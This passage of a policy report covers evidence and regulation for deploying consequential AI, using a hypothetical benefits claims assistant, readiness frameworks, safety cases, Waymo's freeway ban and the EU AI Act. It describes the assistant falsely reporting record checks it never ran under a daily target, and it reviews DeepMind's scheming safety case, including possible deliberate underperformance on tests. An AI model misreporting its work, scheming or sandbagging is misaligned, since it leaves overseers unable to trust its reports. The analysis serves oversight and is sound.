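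The method assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, so it can't account for a new form or for attackers who change their requests after seeing the model's replies. Because it depends on only ten scores, a different sample of test inputs can produce quite a different forecast. The researchers also never checked a forecast for more than 1,000 times as many inputs as the test, so extrapolating from 1,000 files to a billion would be largely guesswork.

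The number of runs needed is another obstacle, because running a file a few hundred times cannot measure a chance of one in a million. The agency would need access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, and even those cover only a specific wording, such as "No medical certificate on file", not every false statement the assistant might make.

### A certificate in two stages

Levy and Perl propose turning this kind of test into a formal certificate. Once a public authority has set the limit, a statistical procedure tests the system against it without requiring access to the model's internal workings.

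In their example of a car's emergency braking system, the tester takes an image in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, then makes many slightly altered copies of it, for example with added glare. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the test. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

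A major advantage of this arrangement is that test results can prove the developer wrong. Anyone can retest the system against the same published limit, and the developer must do so after every significant update.

The braking example is only a proof of concept, however, and reports no measured failure rate. Its limit of one failure per billion hours comes from aviation. Levy and Perl calculate the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 2.3 billion billion images to reach a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. Even for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, it requires about 15,000 cases, whereas a simple count requires 300 cases with no failures.

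The procedure also starts only from images that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures how easily small disturbances change a correct answer and leaves out images the system already gets wrong. An assistant that misread every certificate from one clinic could still get an excellent result on the files it read correctly.

Assuming a normal distribution is a further problem for language models. When researchers replaced random characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the confidence scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, even after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds without a normal distribution. The estimates were still close in one comparison, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. An error of 0.17 percentage points may be tolerable when the limit is 1%, but not when it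 is 0.01%.

One proposed remedy is to limit the certificate to changes that produce a bell curve of confidence scores, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The agency's certificate would then be valid, but it wouldn't cover typing errors, which claimants often make. The agency would do better to collect files that contain these errors and count the failures directly, since a count doesn't depend on how the confidence scores are distributed.

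## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

By the end of testing, the benefits agency has error rates for each group, a count of false reports, and upper limits on how often failures it never saw might occur. These results are in different units, and some may favor deployment while others don't, but the agency needs one decision. It can combine the results into a single score, set a separate minimum standard for each kind of failure, or write an argument that links the evidence to the intended use.

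### Averages and separate minimums

A weighted average multiplies each result by a weight for its importance and adds up the products. Suppose the agency gives accuracy a weight of 60%, and equal treatment and honest reporting 20% each. Two invented versions of the claims assistant might score as follows:

| | Accuracy | Equal treatment | Honest reporting | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
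| Version X | 90 | 98 | 99 | 93.4 |
| Version Y | 97 | 95 | 82 | 93.6 |

Version Y ranks first, although it misreports its own checks in 18% of files. With these weights, each extra point of accuracy offsets three points of false reports, and readers who see only the total can't detect this trade-off.

The ranking also depends on who picked the weights. If the other two weights stay equal, Version X takes the lead once accuracy's weight falls below 59%. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a study of language models that support decisions, treats the weights in its readiness index as design choices. It tests all 286 ways to divide the total weight among four components in steps of a tenth. An agency can easily do the same, and it shouldn't rely on the total score if the ranking changes under reasonable weights.

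Separate minimums solve this problem. If the agency required honest reporting in at least 98% of files, Version Y would fail however accurate it was. But each added minimum increases the chance of rejecting a good system. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass all of them only 60% of the time if there are ten and 36% of the time if there are twenty.

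A minimum can also rule out a system for a failure that matters less than the failures the system prevents. A 6% limit on wrongful approvals would rule out the claims assistant, which wrongly approves 7% of claims, even though it prevents 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. Minimums therefore make most sense for failures that no benefit can offset, such as false reports that undermine the rest of the evidence. The agency can weigh the other errors against each other.

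A system that misses a minimum need not be rejected. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proposes a separate pass-or-fail gate for each kind of evidence about a new policy in an online marketplace. The possible outcomes are to launch the policy, test it live, hold it, or redesign it. A policy that passes every offline gate qualifies only for a live test, because bidders may behave differently once it takes effect. Caseworkers may also change their behavior when they receive the assistant's recommendations in real cases.

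### Readiness levels

NASA began using technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge how mature a piece of space technology was. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted them to machine learning. Each of their ten levels ends with a review, and the group of reviewers widens as the work gets closer to users:

| Level | Work | Review |
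|---|---|---|
| 0 | Develop an idea | The head of the research team checks the reasoning |
| 1 | Run small experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers check their rigour |
| 2 | Test in simulated conditions | Reviewers check that the results support the research claims and that others can reproduce them |
| 3 | Build a prototype | Engineers join to check the software |
| 4 | Demonstrate a real application with real data | Reviewers check usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
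| 5 | Hand over from research to product development | Reviewers confirm that the earlier checks are complete and that stakeholders agree |
| 6 | Write product-quality software | Reviewers check the code, legal compliance and ethics |
| 7 | Connect it to existing systems | Reviewers check data flows, test suites and ethics |
| 8 | Demonstrate the final form under expected conditions | All stakeholders go through every requirement and decide whether to deploy |
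| 9 | Deploy and monitor | Owners and stakeholders repeat the review regularly |

A project can start above level 0. In an earlier version of the framework, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), a team with an off-the-shelf model would start at level 4 but could not skip any level after that. Moving back to an earlier level is normal, and any change to a deployed system returns it to level 7 or lower.

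High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high readiness level. Lavin and colleagues give the example of a tool for examining brain tissue that classifies the five main brain cancers with over 97% accuracy but is only at level 4. According to its record, the tool needs a human expert, and a new source of images would require retraining the whole model.

A system's level is the lowest level of any of its parts, so a strong part can't make up for a weak one. If the claims assistant's model is at level 8 but its connection to the hospital portal is at level 5, the assistant is at level 5. *RAIL* (2026), an automatic classifier that assigns levels to AI projects from written descriptions, applies the same rule. It also ignores plans and promises, and it doesn't count the maturity of a pretrained model toward the level of a new product that uses it.

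Parts that work well separately can still fail together. The assistant and the agency's daily target could each pass every review, yet the target might still lead the assistant to misreport its checks. A level describes how far the work has come, so two systems at level 8 can have very different failure rates. Lavin and colleagues support their framework with examples from their own projects, but these examples can't show how the projects would have gone without it.

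Lavin and Renard measure risk by multiplying the probability that a component fails by the component's value on a scale from 1 to 10. The most important component therefore counts only ten times as much as the least important one. That is a narrow range for a benefits system, where one fault might misplace a comma and another might stop someone's income.

### Readiness classes for fairness evidence

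Two frameworks from 2026 turn measurements of bias into a recommended action. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, sorts systems into five classes: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance, and blocked. The classes draw on a score from 0 to 1:

score = α(1 − D) + β(1 − F) + γ(1 − M) + δ(1 − S)

D is the disagreement between measures of fairness. F is the gap between groups in false positives, and M is the gap in false negatives, or misses. S is how sharply the disagreement changes when the model's cut-off moves. The four weights add up to 1.

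Alsayed tried this on a face recognition model and two attempts to make it fairer. One trained it on balanced batches of examples, and the other, called focal loss, put more emphasis on difficult examples:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in false positives | Gap in misses | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 30.4 points | 69.4 points | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced batches | 79.9% | 20.6 points | 42.4 points | 0.71 | Restricted |
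| Focal loss | 75.1% | 30.4 points | 70.1 points | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

Focal loss made the model less accurate and narrowed neither gap, but the model still moved up a class because the other two components improved. The balanced version had a 42-point gap in misses between groups and still reached the class that allows restricted use. A separate limit on that gap would almost certainly have kept it out of that class.

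The scores don't fit the formula either. Any non-negative weights that give the original model 0.48 would give the balanced version at most 0.68, less than the reported 0.71. Alsayed chose the weights by judgement and leaves testing their effect to future work.

The test covers three versions of one model on a single set of faces, and the paper uses health care only as a context for interpretation. The test illustrates the idea, but nobody should use these classes to approve a system yet. The class depended on the model's cut-off, ranging from blocked at cut-offs below 0.35 to deployable above 0.78, so an approval should state the cut-off it covers.

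*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) proposes four responses to a gap between groups: fix it, collect more data, monitor it, or do nothing. The recommended response depends on the size of the gap and on how strong and reliable the evidence is, and it is an immediate fix in only a fairly small share of possible situations.

This would stop an agency from rebuilding its assistant because of a chance result in 60 files. But evidence about a small group is usually the least reliable, so the agency would need to collect more data about group B more often than about group A. It should protect group B in the meantime, for example by sending that group's uncertain cases to caseworkers.

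### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into sub-claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are objections that would make part of the argument fail.

For the claims assistant, the main claim might be that caseworkers can rely on its reports about hospital records:

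| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It searches the records whenever it says so | A comparison of its reports with the database's own log | Reports of searches that the log doesn't show |
| The records are complete | A comparison with certificates that claimants sent on paper | A clinic that never uploads certificates |
| It reads the records correctly | Experts' readings of the same certificates, counted separately for each group | More misreadings of group B's forms |

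All three sub-claims have to hold. An assistant's skill at reading records doesn't help if it never opened the record. An average would hide that failure, but a safety case makes it obvious. It can also state conditions or compare the system with a baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists both approaches, along with claims that a system is safe because its design restricts what it can do.

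Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an older model, couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that causing such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model lacked at least one of these.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the case. They praised it for being unusually explicit, but found that it didn't define "severe harm" or specify which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked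 the abilities needed for scheming in actual use. The tests also didn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two faulty software releases caused such harm without any stealth. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

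The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection, but the Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that its case was about deliberate harm and these were accidents, but the premise as written covers both. A model with access to a critical system could also do similar damage with a single change.

Reviewers disagree about how to treat unanswered objections, known as open defeaters. Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk until defeaters are resolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks Google DeepMind's case, treats an open defeater as a sign of where more evidence is needed. However, it says more evidence cannot resolve one of its open defeaters, the possibility that long use of AI agents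 will change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways.

A rule that required an answer to every objection would probably block all deployment, since nobody can rule out unforeseeable effects. For each objection left unanswered, the agency should state prominently how much harm could result if the objection is correct, what would limit that harm, and who has accepted the risk.

A developer can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken cases that developers write about their own systems. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind's case had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the company wrote the case to fit its decision, though this doesn't show that it did.

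External reviewers can reduce this problem by trying to prove that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did. They also built counter-cases, which are full arguments against relying on particular parts of the original case. Before it sees the evidence, the agency can help by publishing its main claim, the limits of that claim, and the results that would change its mind. Readers can then see if it rewrites the claim after a bad result.

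### Whether human review catches errors

Many arguments for deployment rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. The number of errors that get through depends on how many the system makes and how many the reviewer catches:

errors that reach people = system's error rate × (1 − share caught)

If the assistant makes a wrong recommendation in 5% of files and caseworkers catch 60% of those errors, 2% of claimants still get a wrong decision. If caseworkers catch only 20%, the figure is 4%.

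The studies described earlier show that human involvement can work well or badly. Radiologists in the Swedish breast screening trial caught more cancers with AI support. But people using chatbots in the British experiment did much worse than the chatbots did alone, and people judging faces deferred to a biased classifier three times as readily as to other people.

One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists are trained to read the image themselves, while members of the public had little basis for judging a chatbot's medical advice. None of these studies directly counted how many AI errors a reviewer caught, so an agency needs its own figure, which it can get by planting errors in the workload. If caseworkers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 72% to 88%.

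*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reviews research which found that busy operators are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. People also tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. One pilot said a single mistake would probably make pilots turn a system off. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add trust to the readiness scale as a separate dimension.

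Barrett and colleagues add that an AI system can produce more work than people can review, and that its errors may be more alike than those of human employees. If a reviewer misses a convincing mistake once, the same mistake may get through in hundreds of files. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore asks what oversight an AI agent would need to reach a target level of reliability, and what that oversight would cost. An agency's safety case shouldn't rely on oversight the agency can't afford.

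### Staged release and withdrawal

An agency can release a system in stages, each providing evidence that the previous one could not. It can start with shadow running, in which the assistant processes real claims but nobody sees its recommendations until a caseworker has decided. This reveals practical problems without harming anyone. Lavin and colleagues recommend it partly because nobody can anticipate every problem with real data, such as a supplier changing a file format without warning.

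Shadow running can't show how caseworkers will respond to the recommendations, so the agency also needs a limited pilot. A pilot can easily be too small to detect harm to one group. Suppose wrongful refusals in group B rise from 3% to 4% with the assistant. The agency would need about 5,300 group B claims handled with the assistant, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. An office that receives 5% of all claims would get only 1,000 group B claims a year.

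Legara and colleagues point out that institutional problems often emerge only after a pilot has started, when the organisation has committed money and reversing course is politically difficult. The agency should therefore decide before the pilot starts which results would end it, and keep enough caseworkers to handle the claims without the assistant.

California requires driverless car companies to go through similar stages. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial use. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000. The company must also prepare a safety case.

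The mileage requirement can expose a badly faulty car, but it is too short to show that a car is safer than a human driver. Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers where it operates have about one injury crash every 264,000 miles. At that rate, a car no safer than the average human driver would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The decision to deploy therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case.

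After the pilot, the agency can widen use gradually, with triggers that pause or withdraw the system. Suppose it expects a wrongful refusal rate of 2% and has experts re-examine 500 random files each month. It could pause the assistant if they find 18 or more wrongful refusals. This trigger would cause a false alarm about once in six years, and if the true rate doubled to 4%, it would detect the change in the first month about 70% of the time. A trigger of 12 would catch more real problems, but it would also pause the system several times a year when the true rate was still 2%.

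A supplier can also make the evidence out of date by changing the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a thirteen-month audit, using 248,400 requests, of bias in how language models judged venture pitches. In that time, suppliers retired two of the models, removed another, and changed a fourth without changing its name. The bias persisted in every model, but each result applied only to the model that produced it. An agency should record exactly which version it approved and regularly run a fixed set of files through the model to detect unannounced changes.

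### Waymo's freeway restriction

A regulator can also withdraw permission for only part of a system's use. In May 2026, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides after its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of about 4,000 vehicles. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo made changes and began returning to freeways on July 29, starting in Phoenix.

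The changes did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

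Waymo's cars also kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. California's new rules allow the department to limit a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, so the department had options between a full ban and no action. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the department has not set a timetable.

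Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries, and its overall crash record was still far better than human drivers'. But a good average across 271 million miles is weak evidence about closed freeway lanes, which make up a tiny part of those miles. Construction workers could be killed there before the average changed noticeably. The failed repair also shows that Waymo's earlier evidence of a fix was not good enough.

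The restriction may also cause harm, since some passengers will make the same journeys in cars with human drivers. The department would need a crash comparison for freeways alone to know whether the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. A short suspension is still reasonable when the fault is specific, has returned after a repair, and could kill someone.

### The decision on the claims assistant

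The claims assistant's results are similarly mixed. It does less harm on average if a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful approval, but group B's rate of wrongful refusal rises from 3% to 4%. In 6 of 300 tests with a target for files closed per day, the assistant reported a record check that it had not performed.

That is a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the target applied to every claim, the agency could expect around 2,000 false reports a year, and possibly as many as 4,300.

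These reports weaken the caseworker's review because they remove the reason to search the records. Suppose the missing check would have revealed a valid certificate in 500 of the 2,000 files. If the assistant wrote "records not checked", caseworkers might search the records and correct 80% of those 500 files, leaving 100 wrongful refusals. If it wrote that it had checked and found nothing, they might correct only 20%, leaving 400.

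Caseworkers also can't tell which of the assistant's reports are false, so to be safe they would have to repeat every check, including those for the 98% of reports that are true. At three minutes each, 100,000 checks would take 5,000 hours a year.

The agency could choose not to use the assistant, use it fully, or use it only to recommend approvals. Under an approvals-only rule, only a caseworker could refuse a claim. If the assistant didn't recommend approval, a caseworker would decide the claim from the full file.

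Shadow running can estimate the effects of this rule, because caseworkers decide every file on their own during that stage. The agency can count how many valid claims both the assistant and the caseworker would have turned down. The results might look like this:

| Per 100,000 claims | No assistant | Approvals only | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, group A | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
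| Wrongful refusals, group B | 600 | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongful approvals | 5,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 |
| Harm if a wrongful refusal is twice as bad | 11,000 | 11,900 | 11,000 |
| Harm if it is four times as bad | 17,000 | 15,300 | 15,000 |
| Harm if it is ten times as bad | 35,000 | 25,500 | 27,000 |

If caseworkers decide as they did before, the approvals-only rule can't increase wrongful refusals in either group, because it only gives each claim an extra chance of approval. That extra chance also increases wrongful approvals. Judged by average harm alone, full use is best if a wrongful refusal is between two and five times as bad as a wrongful approval. But full use breaks the 3% limit for group B, which rules it out. Approvals-only use is then better than no assistant if a wrongful refusal is at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

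The agency also has to deal with the false reports. It should drop the daily target and have the records database log each search where the assistant can't change the entry. Software can then compare every reported check with the log and send the claim to a caseworker if they don't match. This works on live claims, so it doesn't depend on the assistant behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. The log can't show whether the assistant understood what it found, so experts still need to re-examine a random sample of approvals.

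The approvals-only rule may also make caseworkers harsher, because they can guess that the assistant would have refused any file that reaches them without a recommendation. The agency can make that guess less reliable by randomly sending them some files that the assistant would have approved, also without a recommendation.

Group B may also wait longer, because claims the assistant would refuse go to the slower human queue. In the earlier example, these are 30% of group A's claims and 50% of group B's, or 34,000 files a year in total. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 5,700 hours. The agency needs enough caseworkers to do this within a fixed time, or the rule will replace wrongful refusals with long delays.

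If the agency can't provide the independent log or the caseworkers, it should not use the assistant yet. If it can, the best choice is a pilot of the approvals-only rule, large enough to measure results for group B separately. The agency should pause the pilot if group B's wrongful refusal rate rises above 3%, or if wrongful approvals become common enough to outweigh the benefit.

It could reconsider recommendations to refuse once the assistant reads group B's forms as accurately as group A's and completes about 1,500 varied tests, some under time pressure, without reporting a check it hadn't done. That result would put the upper limit on the assistant's false-report rate at 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in the original tests.

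## What laws and official standards require

The benefits agency had to choose its own limits on wrongful refusals and false reports, and most laws on consequential AI would leave that choice to it. They require organisations to test a system, document it or explain its decisions. Of the regimes below, only medical device review produces anything like a pass mark:

| Regime | What must exist before use | Who sees it | Pass mark |
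|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight, "appropriate" accuracy | The provider, and regulators if they ask | Chosen by the provider |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice that the system is in use | The person affected | None |
| US federal "high-impact" AI | A test and an impact assessment | The agency's own officials | None |
| New York City hiring tools | An independent bias audit | The public | None |
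| US medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to an existing device | The FDA | Sometimes, for one device |
| NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing, because both are voluntary | Managers or a private certifier | None |

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Most duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers. The claims assistant would also be on the Annex III list because it helps decide who gets a public benefit.

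A provider can conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does narrow preparatory work. The provider has to document its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval. This could exempt some tools that summarise files, even though a summary can influence a decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which probably limits its use in benefits work.

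Article 9 of the Act covers risk management. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds that it chooses in advance, since the Act does not set them.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must look for and address biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act sets no maximum gap in results between groups. It also doesn't specify whether groups should have equal rates of false refusal or equally reliable refusals, two goals that usually conflict.

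Measuring such a gap requires knowing who belongs to which group, but EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health or religion. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use these data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The benefits agency could then check its own results by ethnicity, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It would also have to restrict access to the data and delete them once it had corrected the bias. The extension does not require such a check.

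Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is one of the few numerical requirements in these articles, and no provision sets the share of mistakes that human review has to catch.

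Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Commission uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system does the job it was designed for, which is broader than the share of answers that are right. False information would count as an accuracy problem whenever it makes the system worse at that job.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The provider's technical documentation must also justify the choice of metrics and give expected accuracy for relevant groups. That is a safeguard because a single accuracy figure can be worthless. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Because melanoma is so rare, an app that told everyone they were healthy could score about as well.

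Deception gets less attention. Since February 2025 the Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI. The ban would apply to a chatbot that tricks people into ruinous purchases, but it is much less clear whether it covers an assistant that falsely tells a caseworker it searched a database. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't mention such misreporting. A careful provider would still list it as a foreseeable risk, and the automatic logs that the Act requires could help expose it.

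*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 87 requirements. Only a minority directly address risks specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most call for a process or a document, and one just requires the provider's contact details in the instructions. The four people who sorted the requirements were AI engineers and researchers, so lawyers might classify some differently. The required documents will help a regulator investigate a bad system, but a provider can complete them all even if its system often fails.

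### Self-assessment and the presumption of conformity

Most providers assess their own compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act requires some to use an outside assessor, called a notified body, but among the uses listed in Annex III this currently affects only biometric systems. A company can therefore sell software for hiring, lending or benefits without an outsider first examining the evidence that it complies. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million, or more for very large companies.

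Before a public agency first uses a high-risk system, the 2024 Act also requires it to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the national authority. The agency doesn't have to wait for the authority's permission to use the system.

Harmonised standards are supposed to show providers what "appropriate" and "sufficiently" mean in practice. The Commission requests them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Following a standard is voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider following it has met the matching legal duties (a "presumption of conformity"). Authorities can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The presumption applies only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, and until then the standard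 is ordinary guidance.

A future accuracy standard might require providers to test on a representative sample and report errors by group. The claims assistant's provider could meet that standard and report that the assistant wrongly refuses 4% of group B's claims. The presumption would then support the provider, unless the standard also set a maximum error rate below 4%.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will, because standards bodies usually avoid difficult moral questions and researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. They expect the standard on accuracy and robustness, still a draft when they wrote, to explain how to choose and validate metrics and what to document.

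### The delay and the first standard

The standards are well behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The amending regulation cites the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

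The delay also affects systems that reach the market before those dates. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment. The 2024 Act set a final compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

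Under this rule, companies don't have to reassess every old product at once. But it also gives providers a reason to rush systems out before the deadline and then avoid changing their design. A provider that found a way to read group B's forms better might hesitate to use it if the change would bring the whole system under the Act.

By October 2026 the EU had cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development, including one on risk management that Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as a draft. The only presumption of conformity available therefore concerns how a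 provider organises its work, and providers still have no official answer on how accurate their systems must be.

The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Benefit claimants have good reason to want to see the committees' work, because decisions about how to test a benefits system will influence who loses a benefit by mistake.

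### Two attempts to apply the duties

Researchers have tried to work through the requirements without waiting for the standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assessed software that recognises emotions in faces, built for an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and bans most uses of it in workplaces and schools.

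The researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version of the software failed because its data didn't include enough information on race, age and other characteristics to test for fairness. They switched to data that did, then fixed further problems that testing revealed, including inconsistent performance. The improved version was more accurate and passed on both reliability and fairness.

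This shows that an assessment can lead to a better system, especially when the assessors run tests as well as read documents. But the researchers had time to assess only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. The four they left out include transparency, safety and human control. They also built the software they were judging. They accept that passing the assessment doesn't establish compliance with the Act, partly because Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the law.

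Their system would in fact have needed assessment by a notified body. The Act lets providers of biometric systems assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or official specifications that serve the same purpose, and the relevant ones don't exist yet.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act and its documentation rules into a list of questions for a hiring system. Academics developed the list with software developers and compliance staff at a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. In their scenario, a language model bought from another company extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision.

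The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance, including the parts that depend on the purchased model, but the model's developer may not disclose the technical information the company needs to demonstrate compliance. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to share information, though Punzi and colleagues found that gaps may remain. These gaps can also prevent the employer from overseeing the system properly.

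The company can still test the model by swapping the names on CVs, comparing error rates across groups, and repeating both tests when the model changes. Applicants would learn more about their chances from these tests than from a description of the training data. But the tests might not satisfy a duty to document that data, so a hiring system could perform well and still be hard to certify. Punzi and colleagues illustrate their questions with a simplified example and leave a trial on a working system to later research, so it isn't yet clear how often missing information would prevent compliance.

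### Colorado's move from prevention to review

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that resembled the EU's approach. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete impact assessments. The state delayed the law and then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, was signed in May 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and instead requires organisations to tell people that they use an automated system, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review.

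Apart from the notice, these protections come after the decision. They can work well against false information about an individual. A claimant told "No medical certificate on file" knows whether they sent one, though the caseworker may not. The remedy works whether the assistant misread the certificate or lied about looking for it, as long as the reviewer checks the original records instead of the assistant's account of them.

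Review after the decision is much weaker against an error that affects a whole group. Someone who loses a benefit can't tell from one letter that the assistant misreads forms from a particular clinic. People also have to ask for a review. Suppose an agency under a law like Colorado's makes 1,200 wrongful refusals a year in group A and 800 in group B, and that reviewers correct 80% of the wrongful refusals they see. If 15% of the wrongly refused people in group A ask for a review, but only 5% in group B do, the results are:

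| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,200 | 800 |
| Reviews requested | 180 | 40 |
| Corrected | 144 | 32 |
| Remaining | 1,056 | 768 |
| Remaining, as a share of all claims | 1.3% | 3.8% |

More than 90% of the wrongful refusals remain after review. Review lowered the rate for both groups, but group B's rate went from 2.7 times group A's to 2.9 times.

The case for Colorado's change is that an impact assessment can be expensive and go unread, while an explanation goes to the person with the most reason to check it. A small employer may also find it easier to reconsider one application than to assess a complicated system. But a state could require both. A test before use could find the unreadable forms, and a right to review could catch errors the test missed.

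### US federal agencies and New York employers

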